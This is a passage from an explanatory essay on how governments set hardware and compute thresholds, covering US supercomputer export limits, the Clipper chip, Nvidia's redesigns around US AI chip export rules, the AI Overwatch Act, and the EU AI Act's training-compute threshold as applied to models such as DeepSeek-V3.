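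Replacing it took until 2006, partly because the alternatives had problems too. GAO listed 12 ideas. Officials could count processors, but computer scientists did not agree on what a processor was. They could use a standard test program, but designers might tune their machines to it. They could restrict networking equipment, but factories all over the world made it. They could attach a device to each exported computer that reported back to the United States, but the owner might tamper with it, and even an intact device could not detect how the computer was used.

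Some people wanted to abandon the limit. In January 2001 President Clinton said that he favoured ending the controls because no meaningful standard existed, but the 1997 law required him to keep them. In May 2003 the House of Representatives rejected a repeal by 217 votes to 207. McLoughlin and Fergusson report the opposing argument that an imperfect measure everyone understood was better than none.

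Enforcement was patchy even where the measure worked. After the 1996 relaxation, a subsidiary of IBM illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. It pleaded guilty and paid the maximum fine, $8.5 million. The United States asked for the computers back, but after two years of negotiation Russia agreed only to move them to a commercial centre in the same town. American inspectors could visit an exported machine to confirm where it was, but they could not check what it was doing. China allowed no such visits until 1998. By January 2002 there was a backlog of about 700 inspections, some of them for computers that were no longer fast enough to need a licence.

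### Weighted teraflops

In 2004, according to GAO, a panel of government and industry experts agreed on a simpler measure called adjusted peak performance, which is expressed in weighted teraflops. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, adopted it in December 2005, and the United States switched to it on 24 April 2006.

For each processor *i*, let *Rᵢ* be the peak number of additions and multiplications per second, in trillions, on numbers of at least 64 bits. The machine's rating is the sum of *WᵢRᵢ* over all its processors, where the weight *Wᵢ* is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. A vector processor, the kind in many purpose-built supercomputers, applies one instruction to a list of numbers at once. Vector processors got a higher weight because they came closer to their peak speed on real scientific programs.

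The new formula corrected two faults in MTOPS, which had overstated the performance of machines built from ordinary processors relative to vector supercomputers and had become hard to calculate. The calculation sometimes required confidential design details, and even then experts could disagree about the result. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes that an exporter could usually calculate the new rating from a manufacturer's published specifications.

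The measure still did not cover clusters as a whole. Two examples in the bureau's guide use AMD processors rated at 0.00156 weighted teraflops each. A cluster of four-processor servers joined by Ethernet, the ordinary office network, has a rating of 0.00624 however many servers it contains, because only the fastest single server counts. A Cray XT3 with 4,096 processors has a rating of 6.39, because all the processors count when Cray's own network joins them. The new licence threshold was 0.75, so a Cray with 481 of these processors needed a licence, but an Ethernet cluster of the four-processor servers did not, whatever its size.

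Treating specially designed networks differently from standard ones made some sense. They made better supercomputers, and few companies sold them, so officials could realistically control them. But the rule treated InfiniBand, a fast network sold as a standard product, the same as Ethernet. A manufacturer could therefore stay below the threshold by choosing a standard network.

The formula was also designed for the scientific simulations that worried officials, so any processor that could not do 64-bit arithmetic had a rating of zero. It defined a class of machines precisely, but that class excluded an important new kind of processor. Google's first TPU, which used 8-bit integers, would have scored zero.

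Officials also could not show how they had chosen the 0.75 threshold. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that 28 of the 29 computers licensed under strict conditions since 2002 could now go to countries such as China without a licence. The Commerce Department replied that it had reviewed the controls thoroughly for two years. The Defense Department said that computing changed too fast for anyone to list every military use, and that many of the exported machines were becoming obsolete. GAO answered that a computer too old for the US government might still be useful to another country's military. The Defense Department was probably right that no one could list every military use, which meant that the law required an assessment the agencies could not make.

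### The Clipper chip

The export limits restricted who could buy a fast computer, but with Clipper the government wanted to change what was inside products, including those for Americans. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced the chip on 16 April as part of a "voluntary program" with industry.

Encryption scrambles a message using a secret number, called a key, and someone with the right key can unscramble it. In key escrow, a third party holds a copy of the key in case the authorities need it. *The Clipper Chip* (Denning, 1993), a technical summary from the week the chip was announced, describes a tamper-proof chip. Each chip had its own permanent key, which was split between two escrow agencies so that neither could reconstruct it alone.

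For every call, the two telephones agreed on a new temporary key. The chip encrypted this key with its own permanent key and sent the result with the call, along with a number identifying the chip. Police with legal authority to tap the line could use the number to request both parts of the permanent key. They could then recover the temporary key and listen to the conversation. Anyone else who intercepted the call would hear only noise.

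The government's case for Clipper rested on the spread of cheap encryption. The White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) accepted that encryption helped Americans protect business secrets and personal privacy, but said that terrorists, drug dealers and other criminals could use it too. Wiretaps would stop working if every telephone had strong encryption. Clipper offered stronger protection than many products then on sale, and splitting the keys meant that no single corrupt official could listen in. Some lawyers outside the government also considered the scheme secure and legally sound.

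No law required anyone to use the chip or banned other encryption. To make the chip compulsory, Congress would have had to ban competing products, including free software already on the internet. Instead, the government relied on its own purchasing to spread the chip. According to the White House, the president directed the Attorney General to buy encryption devices with money from confiscated assets. AT&T immediately announced that it would put the chip in its secure telephones. In February 1994 the Commerce Department approved the system as a voluntary federal standard, which allowed agencies to buy it. If enough agencies did, companies that dealt with the government might want compatible telephones, and the price might fall.

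Some readers doubted that the programme would stay small. The official fact sheet said that the Attorney General would "request" makers of communications hardware with encryption to install the government's chips. May (1993), who forwarded the text to a mailing list as *White House Public Encryption Management Fact Sheet*, remarked that this wording suggested the programme would cover more than voice calls.

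### Why Clipper failed

Opposition began on the day of the announcement, when Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an association of computer specialists, called for public debate (Banisar, 1993, *CPSR Statement on White House Plan*). One complaint was that the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence agency, had designed the encryption method and kept it secret, so outside experts could not check whether it was secure, and buyers had to trust an agency whose work includes intercepting communications.

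Companies also objected on commercial grounds. A foreign bank or ministry had little reason to buy a telephone whose keys the US government held. The government could pressure American manufacturers but not foreign ones, so critics expected strong encryption without escrow to come from abroad, spread into the United States and take business from American firms. Meanwhile, programmers were releasing free encryption software, such as PGP for messages and, later, PGPfone for calls.

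This competition also undermined the policing argument, since a careful criminal could choose a product without escrow. The government replied that even terrorists had to talk to banks and suppliers, who would use Clipper. That answer would have been reasonable if nearly everyone had adopted the chip, but it had few buyers.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, published a flaw in the Clipper chip's system for police access. The chip was supposed to work only if a call carried the information police needed to decrypt it, but the check on this information was so weak that a user could keep the encryption while making the police access useless. The check was part of the chip, so fixing it properly required new hardware. The flaw embarrassed the government but probably did not decide the outcome, since people who wanted to avoid escrow already had easier ways to do so.

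The Clipper chip was defunct by 1996. The only significant buyer of telephones containing it had been the Justice Department. The government then offered looser export controls for encryption software that included key escrow, but free software soon made that offer largely irrelevant. The government's export rules also led to lawsuits over whether code counts as speech.

Clipper is weak evidence about whether a compulsory feature would fail, because the government never made it mandatory. The government tried to persuade people to accept a feature designed for someone else's benefit through an official standard and federal purchases, and it failed. Clipper was also unusually easy to replace, since a program on an ordinary computer could encrypt a message just as well. An AI developer who objects to a feature in an accelerator cannot replace the chip with software and would have to find another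 manufacturer. A requirement that applied only to American chips would leave that option open, just as foreign telephone buyers could turn to other manufacturers in 1993.

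## US export thresholds for AI chips and the chips designed to fit them

In October 2022 the United States went back to numerical limits on computing hardware, but for single chips instead of whole computers. Officials wanted to slow China's development of AI for weapons and surveillance by withholding the accelerators that developers use to train large models. Nvidia, which made most of those accelerators, responded to each new limit by designing a chip that fell just below it.

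### The 2022 rule and the A800

The 2022 rule required an export licence for any chip that met two conditions. Its speed rating, meaning trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the numbers, had to be at least 4,800, and its links to other chips had to carry at least 600 gigabytes a second, counting both directions. Officials evidently chose both thresholds to cover Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its rating is 312 × 16, or 4,992, and its links carry exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

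Multiplying by the bit length stops a company from changing a chip's rating by quoting its speed in a different number format. The A100 does 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and 624 × 8 is again 4,992. The old MTOPS formula also adjusted for bit length.

The condition on links made sense for training, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange results. It also spared gaming cards, which have fast arithmetic but slow links. But a chip needed a licence only if it met the thresholds for both links and arithmetic, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by slowing either one. In November 2022, a month after the rule, it announced the A800, an A100 with its links cut to 400 gigabytes a second and its arithmetic unchanged.

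The H800 followed in March 2023. It was a version of the new H100 with links of 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. Both chips perform 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That gives them a rating of 15,832, more than three times the speed limit, but Chinese companies could still buy the H800 without a licence.

Nvidia had switched off some of the links on a finished product instead of designing a new accelerator, so officials got hardly any of the warning that the long lead times of chip development would otherwise have given them.

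### Total processing performance and performance density

The government closed this gap in October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old definition of a controlled chip with what it called simplified paragraphs. The condition on links disappeared, and the speed rating became total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × *M* × *b*

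Here *M* is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, and *b* is the bit length. The factor of 2 reflects the two operations in each step. The exporter calculates TPP for every number format the chip supports and uses the highest result. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* puts the TPP of Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell-generation chip, at 60,000, based on 4-bit arithmetic (15,000 trillion operations per second times 4). On 16-bit numbers, the same chip would score about 40,000 at most.

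Nvidia could have avoided a limit on TPP alone by cutting an H100 into four smaller chips. Each would have had a TPP of 3,958, below 4,800, and a buyer could have ordered four times as many. The bureau therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. An H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is 15,832 / 814, or about 19.4, and each quarter of it would have the same density. The limits for data-centre chips were as follows.

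| TPP | Performance density at which a chip needs a licence |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 2,400 to 4,799 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to 2,399 | 3.2 or more |
| Below 1,600 | None |

Nvidia would have to cut an H100 into ten pieces for each piece to escape these limits. Making a chip bigger to lower its density does not help much either. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 has a density below 1.6 only if it covers more than 1,500 square millimetres, and the machines that print leading-edge chips can expose only about 858 square millimetres at a time. The effective TPP ceiling for a chip made from a single piece of silicon was therefore 2,400. Manufacturers also could not lower the density by adding cheap old circuits to the package, because only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area.

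Companies had complained about the 2022 rule, and the bureau published their comments with its replies. One commenter thought only a small group of specialists could understand the rule. Another said the bureau had not seemed ready to explain it just after publication. Several wanted more consultation and more time before such rules took effect. The bureau disagreed that the rule was so hard to follow, but it simplified the calculation. On timing, it said a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and components.

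Consulting on a threshold before it takes effect helps regulators find mistakes, such as a rule that covers only chips meeting two conditions, which a company can avoid by staying under one of them. But it also reveals the limit to the companies it targets. The US Bureau of Industry and Security compromised by publishing binding rules first and asking for comments afterwards. The 2023 rule nominally gave 30 days' notice, but within a week the government had told Nvidia that the main limits applied to its data-centre chips immediately.

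### The H20

By November 2023 Nvidia had a new set of chips for China, the most important of which was the H20. It performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400. At that TPP, a chip needs a licence if its density reaches 3.2. Nvidia made the H20 from the same 814-square-millimetre silicon as the H100 and disabled most of its arithmetic circuits. The disabled circuits still count towards the chip's area, so its density is 2,368 / 814, or 2.9, which is below the threshold.

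Nvidia's smaller L20 had a density of about 3.1. In China, the company replaced its RTX 4090 gaming card, which had a TPP of nearly 5,300, with the RTX 4090 D, at just under 4,800.

The table shows how each redesign followed the rule in force. Links and memory bandwidth are in gigabytes a second.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Links | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 |
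| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

The H20 had the full 900 gigabytes a second of bandwidth between chips because the rule no longer limited the speed of those links. The rule had never limited memory bandwidth, and the H20 had more of it than the H100, which China could not buy.

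In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that if a company redesigned an AI chip around a particular limit, she was "going to control it the very next day." The government took until April 2025, under the next president, to impose such a control.

### Why memory bandwidth mattered

The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP, which makes it a poor chip for training. Low TPP matters less for running a finished model, because memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a chip can generate an answer.

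A model with 70 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers has 70 gigabytes of weights. An H100 can read 3,350 gigabytes a second, or all the weights about 48 times, which limits it to about 48 tokens a second for one user. The H20's limit is 57. The H100 is much faster at processing the prompt. A 10,000-token prompt requires about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, two per parameter for each token. At 8 bits, that takes the H100 0.7 seconds and the H20 nearly five.

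In practice a company serves many users at once, which reduces the H20's advantage. A chip reads the weights once to generate a token for every user. The H20 takes 17.5 milliseconds to read the weights and 0.47 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for each user, and the two can overlap. Beyond 37 users, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. The H100 takes 21 milliseconds to read the weights, but the arithmetic barely slows it until it has almost 300 users. It becomes faster than the H20 at about 44 users, and with 200 it is more than four times as fast.

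These are ideal figures. Long texts shift the comparison back in the H20's favour, because an attention layer also has to read each user's stored keys and values, which users don't share. Reasoning models produce very long texts, and Chinese companies ordered H20s in large numbers after OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 the following January. The 2023 limits suited an industry whose heaviest work was training. They did not cover memory bandwidth, which became much more valuable less than a year later because developers used existing models differently, even though the chips had not changed.

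### How DeepSeek fitted a model to the H800

Export rules for chips can also influence the design of models. The best documented case is V3, which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released in December 2024. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, and it uses about 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s. In May 2025, its engineers explained how they had adapted the model to those chips in a paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*.

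Each server holds eight H800s, connected by Nvidia's reduced links. These carry 200 gigabytes a second in each direction, of which DeepSeek could use about 160. Between servers, each chip has an ordinary network connection of 50 gigabytes a second. In most layers of V3, the router picks eight of 256 experts for each token. The paper describes an arrangement that spreads the experts over eight servers, 32 to a server. If a token's eight experts were all on different servers, the sending chip would have to send the token over the slower network eight times.

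DeepSeek limited the router to experts on at most four servers for each token. The token crosses the network once for each server, then travels over the faster links inside the server to the right chips. This cuts the worst case from eight network crossings to four, but the router sometimes can't use the expert it would otherwise have picked.

The calculation behind this design depends on the H800's reduced links. The links inside a server carry 160 gigabytes a second, 3.2 times the network's 50, so they can deliver a token to 3.2 experts in the time the network takes to bring it to the server once. DeepSeek calculated that with four servers it could use up to 13 experts per token without extra communication time. On an H100, whose links carry 450 gigabytes a second each way, the result would have been different. DeepSeek also avoided tensor parallelism during training, which splits a single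 matrix multiplication across several chips, because the H800's links made it inefficient.

Even so, up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, about 15%, moved data instead of calculating. DeepSeek would have lost some of that capacity on H100s as well, since the network between servers is the same.

The export rule influenced how V3 chooses its experts and how DeepSeek divided the work of training, though the US government had not been aiming at either. It would be going too far to say that the rule produced V3, because Google had described large mixtures of experts years earlier and any engineer with a slow network would want to limit traffic between servers. The government had abolished the limit on links 14 months before V3 came out, but the H800s that Chinese companies had bought under the old rule were still in their data centres.

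### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter, without publishing a rule, that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. According to press reports, Intel told its Chinese customers that the limits were 1,400 gigabytes a second for memory bandwidth, 1,100 for interconnect bandwidth and 1,700 for the sum. The letter brought back interconnect bandwidth as a criterion a year and a half after the bureau had removed it. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for H20s it could no longer sell.

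The ban lasted three months. In July the US government said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay it 15% of its H20 revenue from China. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter when the ban came in to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, in return for a quarter of the revenue. The H200 matches the arithmetic performance of the H100 and H800 and has more memory bandwidth than they do. Its TPP is therefore also 15,832, nearly seven times that of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the formal terms on 15 January 2026 in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

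The new rule kept the licence requirement but changed how officials decide applications. Previously they applied a presumption of denial, refusing an application unless there was an exceptional reason to grant it. For exports to China, they now decide case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second, so officials had once again set the limits just above an existing product.

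This time, however, a company could not design a new chip to fit, because a chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The applicant must also explain any change to the chip's specifications since launch. Suppose Nvidia halved a B200, an earlier Blackwell chip with a TPP of 36,000 and a memory bandwidth of 8,000. The resulting chip would have a TPP of 18,000 and a bandwidth of 4,000, well within both limits, but as a new product it would still face the presumption of denial. The condition is crude and will eventually leave only obsolete chips on the list, but it removes the incentive that produced the A800 and the H20.

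Exports of a product to China also may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, and the exporter must show that they will not delay any American order. An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test a sample from each shipment there to confirm the TPP, memory bandwidth and other specifications in the application. Earlier rules relied on what manufacturers published, so the testing gives officials better information, but only about the hardware and only until the chips leave the country.

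The Bureau of Industry and Security expected about 100 more licence applications a year.

### The AI Overwatch Act

The executive branch made all these changes and could reverse them just as quickly. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill in Congress, would write the limits into law. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced one version in April 2026 with support from both parties.

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) sets up two classes of chip. One class, "covered" chips, needs an individual licence for export to China and a few other countries, and the government must send Congress each application, with a set of certifications, at least 30 days before approving it. The definition of "covered" includes everything on the bureau's existing list and anything "functionally equivalent or substantially similar". It also repeats the 2023 limits on TPP and density and adds the bandwidth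 limits from the 2025 letters: 1,400 gigabytes a second for memory, 1,100 for links or 1,700 combined. The H20's memory bandwidth is enough to make it a covered chip.

The bill would require officials to refuse every licence for a "restricted" chip, defined as one with a TPP of at least 21,000, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 21. The density limit is slightly above the H200's 19.4 and would cover the halved B200, at about 22. For any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026, the much lower 2023 limits would apply instead. Like the bureau's January rule, the bill uses a cutoff date to stop companies from designing new chips to fit the higher limits.

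However, the bill does this only for speed, because its definition of a restricted chip contains no limit on bandwidth. Nvidia could build a successor to the H20 with a TPP of 2,390, a density of 2.9 and twice the memory bandwidth, and the chip would be covered but not restricted. Officials could still refuse it a licence, but the bill would not require them to do so permanently. Another weakness is the exclusion of chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in a data center", which depends partly on how a company markets its chips.

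The bill would also make its limits hard to update. It fixes the method of calculating TPP as the regulations stood on 1 January 2026, as did a June amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). Under the Senate text, the bureau could not change the numerical limits until two years after the government had sent Congress a national AI strategy, and it would then need a majority vote of an interagency committee and 30 days' notice to Congress. Between the A100 of 2020 and the B300 of 2025, the TPP of Nvidia's best chip rose twelvefold. A fixed limit will cover more and more ordinary products over time, as happened with the computer limits of the 1990s. Supporters would probably say the rigidity is the bill's purpose, since it prevents the next president from trading the limits away.

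Later drafts softened the ban. The April text had no end date for restricted chips. In July the Senate included the act in its version of the annual defence bill. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) describes an 18-month bar on the most advanced chips, with certification to Congress for lesser ones. On 8 December, House and Senate negotiators published their combined text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Chris McGuire, a national security official under President Biden, told Reuters that the combined text would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for the next 18 months and require licences for remote access to AI chips.

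Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote on the bill that week. It would then need Senate approval and the president's signature. Its chances looked better than those of its predecessor, the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers first. The Senate passed that bill in 2025, but according to Lawfare, negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia.

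If the bar becomes law, it will expire in mid-2028. That is roughly one generation of chips, so a company planning its products now could wait for it to expire.

### Whether the thresholds worked

Critics of the thresholds can point out that Nvidia found a way round each rule in about a month, while the government took a year to restrict the A800 and H800 and 18 months to restrict the H20. Meanwhile, Nvidia's revenue from China and Hong Kong rose from $10.3 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2024 to $17.1 billion in the next. DeepSeek trained V3, which was close to the best American models of its day, in about two months on chips that Nvidia had built to comply with the first rule. Chinese laboratories have stayed close, most recently with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

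The other reading, that the controls worked, rests on what those chips lacked. The H800 lost only some interconnect bandwidth, but the H20 had 85% less computing performance than the H100. No Chinese company could legally import anything close to a Blackwell chip. FDD Action (2026), a lobby group that supports the Overwatch Act, notes that Chinese founders have named computing power, not money or engineers, as the main limit on their progress. It also quotes Lin Junyang, then one of Alibaba's AI leaders, as saying that American computing resources might be "one to two orders of magnitude larger than ours". The group has an interest in showing that controls work, but Lin had no obvious reason to exaggerate his company's weakness.

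The performance of Chinese models does not show whether the export thresholds have worked, because we do not know how good the models would have been with unlimited chips. A laboratory can also train a strong model on modest hardware and then lack the capacity to serve it to many customers. Some of the computing power came from smuggled chips or data centres rented abroad, neither of which a threshold on chip design can prevent.

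A threshold also does little if Chinese buyers can get an equivalent chip at home. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Even those were not all Chinese-made, since Huawei had obtained more than two million dies from TSMC through intermediaries, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. FDD Action says Huawei's Ascend chips have lower memory bandwidth, weaker links and immature software. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Ascend chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's.

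Kessler's figure allows a rough comparison with the H20, of which analysts think Nvidia sold about a million in 2024. Suppose that all 200,000 of the chips Huawei could make a year later were its best model at the time, the Ascend 910C, with a TPP of about 12,500 and a memory bandwidth of 3,200 gigabytes a second. Their combined TPP, the quantity that the rule limited, would be about 2.5 billion, slightly more than that of the million H20s. But the H20s had more than six times as much combined memory bandwidth, the quantity that matters most for writing long answers.

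Both readings are partly right, and they differ mainly in the standard used to judge a rule. The thresholds did constrain design. Nvidia, the world's most valuable chip company, changed its products within weeks to satisfy them, and no government has forced a similar change in a model architecture. But officials twice limited the wrong quantities, and each time they took a year or more to correct the mistake. The April 2025 letters were the first measure to include every quantity that had mattered so far, but the government reversed their effect three months later for political reasons unrelated to how the letters defined the restricted chips.

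Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that restrictions mostly help Huawei by giving it the Chinese market. A guaranteed market does help fund better chips, and Chinese officials turned away the H20 when it became available again, but Huawei has been limited by supply rather than demand. For the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year and only 2% as much in 2027, because Nvidia's chips were improving faster. He supports the controls, and forecasts of Chinese production have been wrong before. If he is roughly right, Huawei's output is low less because of the thresholds for finished chips than because of the separate controls on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory. Without those controls, Chinese factories could by now be making far more chips.

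## The training-compute threshold in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, places extra duties on developers that use more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train a model. Officials can buy a chip and test its speed, but training happens in private data centres, and officials cannot tell from the finished model how many operations were used. The rule therefore relies on developers to count them. It also relies on a link between operations and capability, which a new architecture can change.

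### The presumption and the exceptions

The Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

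A smaller group of models carries what the Act calls systemic risk. A model belongs to this group if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). These capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has them. The provider, usually the developer, must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

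A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve chips well before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before they start. Officials should therefore hear about a large model before it exists, which is more warning than they get of a new architecture. But the provider has to report only the number of operations, to two significant figures, and how it estimated that number.

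A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model is an exception. It must use actual or predicted test results to show that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, and the evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Safety measures do not count as grounds for an exception. The duties apply while the European Commission decides. The Commission strongly advises providers who contest the classification to describe the model's architecture, number of parameters and training data. Officials may therefore learn more about a model's design when its provider contests the classification than when the provider simply notifies them.

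Suppose a European company trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations while its largest competitors use ten times as much. The company would have a reasonable case that its model should not be classified as posing systemic risk, because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold and does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level. It would have to make that case again for its next model.

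The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria the Commission should consider. Some concern how the developer made the model, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the data, and the training compute or its cost. Others concern what the model can do, including its test results, its autonomy and the tools it can use. The rest concern its reach, including its number of registered end users and its impact on the EU market, which is presumed to be high once the model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) studied the reach criterion for the Commission's research service in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*.

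### What developers have to count

The Act counts computation intended to improve a model before deployment, including computation used to generate training data with other models. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, the European Commission wants it to count the computation for all 100. Developers need not count safety tests, failed experiments or the training of separate models that score answers. An estimate may be wrong by up to 30%, so a company that reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations in good faith could have used slightly more than 10²⁵.

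Companies can estimate the total from their hardware:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* is the number of seconds they ran, *H* is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and *U* is the average share of that peak they achieved. The other method is to work out from the architecture how many operations the model performs for each piece of data, then multiply by the amount of data.

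Unlike the US export rules for chips, the EU rule counts every operation equally, whatever the length of the numbers. A cluster that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles its speed and can reach the threshold in half the time. The Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines a floating-point operation as one "involving floating-point numbers", so a developer who managed to train a model entirely with integers could argue that the model's total was zero. Nobody currently trains leading models that way.

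A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model took 10²⁶ operations to train, a company could use 3 × 10²⁵ operations to modify it, three times the threshold for a new model, without taking on a provider's duties. The Commission calls the one-third figure indicative and says that few modifications currently reach it.

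### DeepSeek-V3 and the assumption about architecture

For an ordinary transformer, the architecture-based method reduces to a short formula:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. In a mixture-of-experts model, most parameters are not used for a given token, so *P* has to be the number of active parameters.

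DeepSeek trained V3, the mixture of experts that it adapted to the H800, on 14.8 trillion tokens.

| | Parameters counted | Training compute | Against the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 37 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | A third of it |
| If every parameter were used | 671 billion | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | Six times it |

Two models of the same size, trained on the same data, can therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold, depending on how many experts the router picks. V3 would have crossed it after about 2.5 trillion tokens if every parameter were in use, but as built it would have needed 45 trillion. The second figure is the legally correct one because the Act counts operations, not parameters. The European Commission defines *P* in its short formula as the total number of parameters, but limits the formula to "some dense" transformers. Applying it to V3 would overestimate the model's training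 compute by a factor of 18.

That difference partly reflects capability, since a model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would probably be better than V3. But V3 is also far better than an ordinary model with 37 billion parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Five months later, V3 matched or beat it on most of the tests that DeepSeek published, with less than a tenth of the training compute. Based on compute alone, the Act would presume systemic risk only for Llama.

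The hardware method gives a different figure for V3. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. If the chips ran at half of their 16-bit peak speed, as the Commission assumes in its examples, the total is 5 × 10²⁴ operations. That is 50% more than the other method gives, so the chips must have run at about a third of their peak speed. DeepSeek could look up the actual speed in its records, but an inspector who knew only the number of chips and the dates could not determine it.

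The short formula also ignores the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. According to a footnote in the guidelines, omitting this work is safe if the model has many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens it reads at once. For a text of 120,000 tokens, a twelfth is 10,000, and every language model has far more parameters than that. The footnote appears to misstate the condition. The formula comes from a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who compared that twelfth with the model's width, the length of the list of numbers it carries for each token. V3's width is 7,168, so the formula holds for the short texts that made up most of its training but would fail if a developer trained mainly on very long ones. A hybrid model would add fewer of these comparison operations for the same texts.

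A new architecture would matter more than any of this. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that in 2023 the transformer was 352 times as efficient as the LSTM. If a successor improved on the transformer by the same factor, it could match a transformer trained with 10²⁵ operations using only about 3 × 10²², which is below even the 10²³ threshold for general-purpose models. The Act's 10²⁵ threshold makes sense only for architectures about as efficient as those of 2023, though the Act doesn't tie it to any architecture.

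### Other ways to gain capability

Developers can also improve a model without a new architecture or much addition to its training-compute count. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (February 2025) listed distillation, reinforcement learning and better efficiency as reasons to doubt compute thresholds.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model (the student) to imitate a large one (the teacher). The guidelines exclude the computation used to train the teacher from the student's total. For example, training a student with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²³ operations. If a teacher with 100 billion active parameters generated a trillion of those tokens, that took another 2 × 10²³ operations, at two per parameter per token. The student's total is then about a ninth of the threshold, even if training the teacher took 10²⁶ operations. The exclusion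 is defensible, since otherwise every small model that learned from a large one would count as a large model, but it means the total can omit most of the computation behind a student's abilities.

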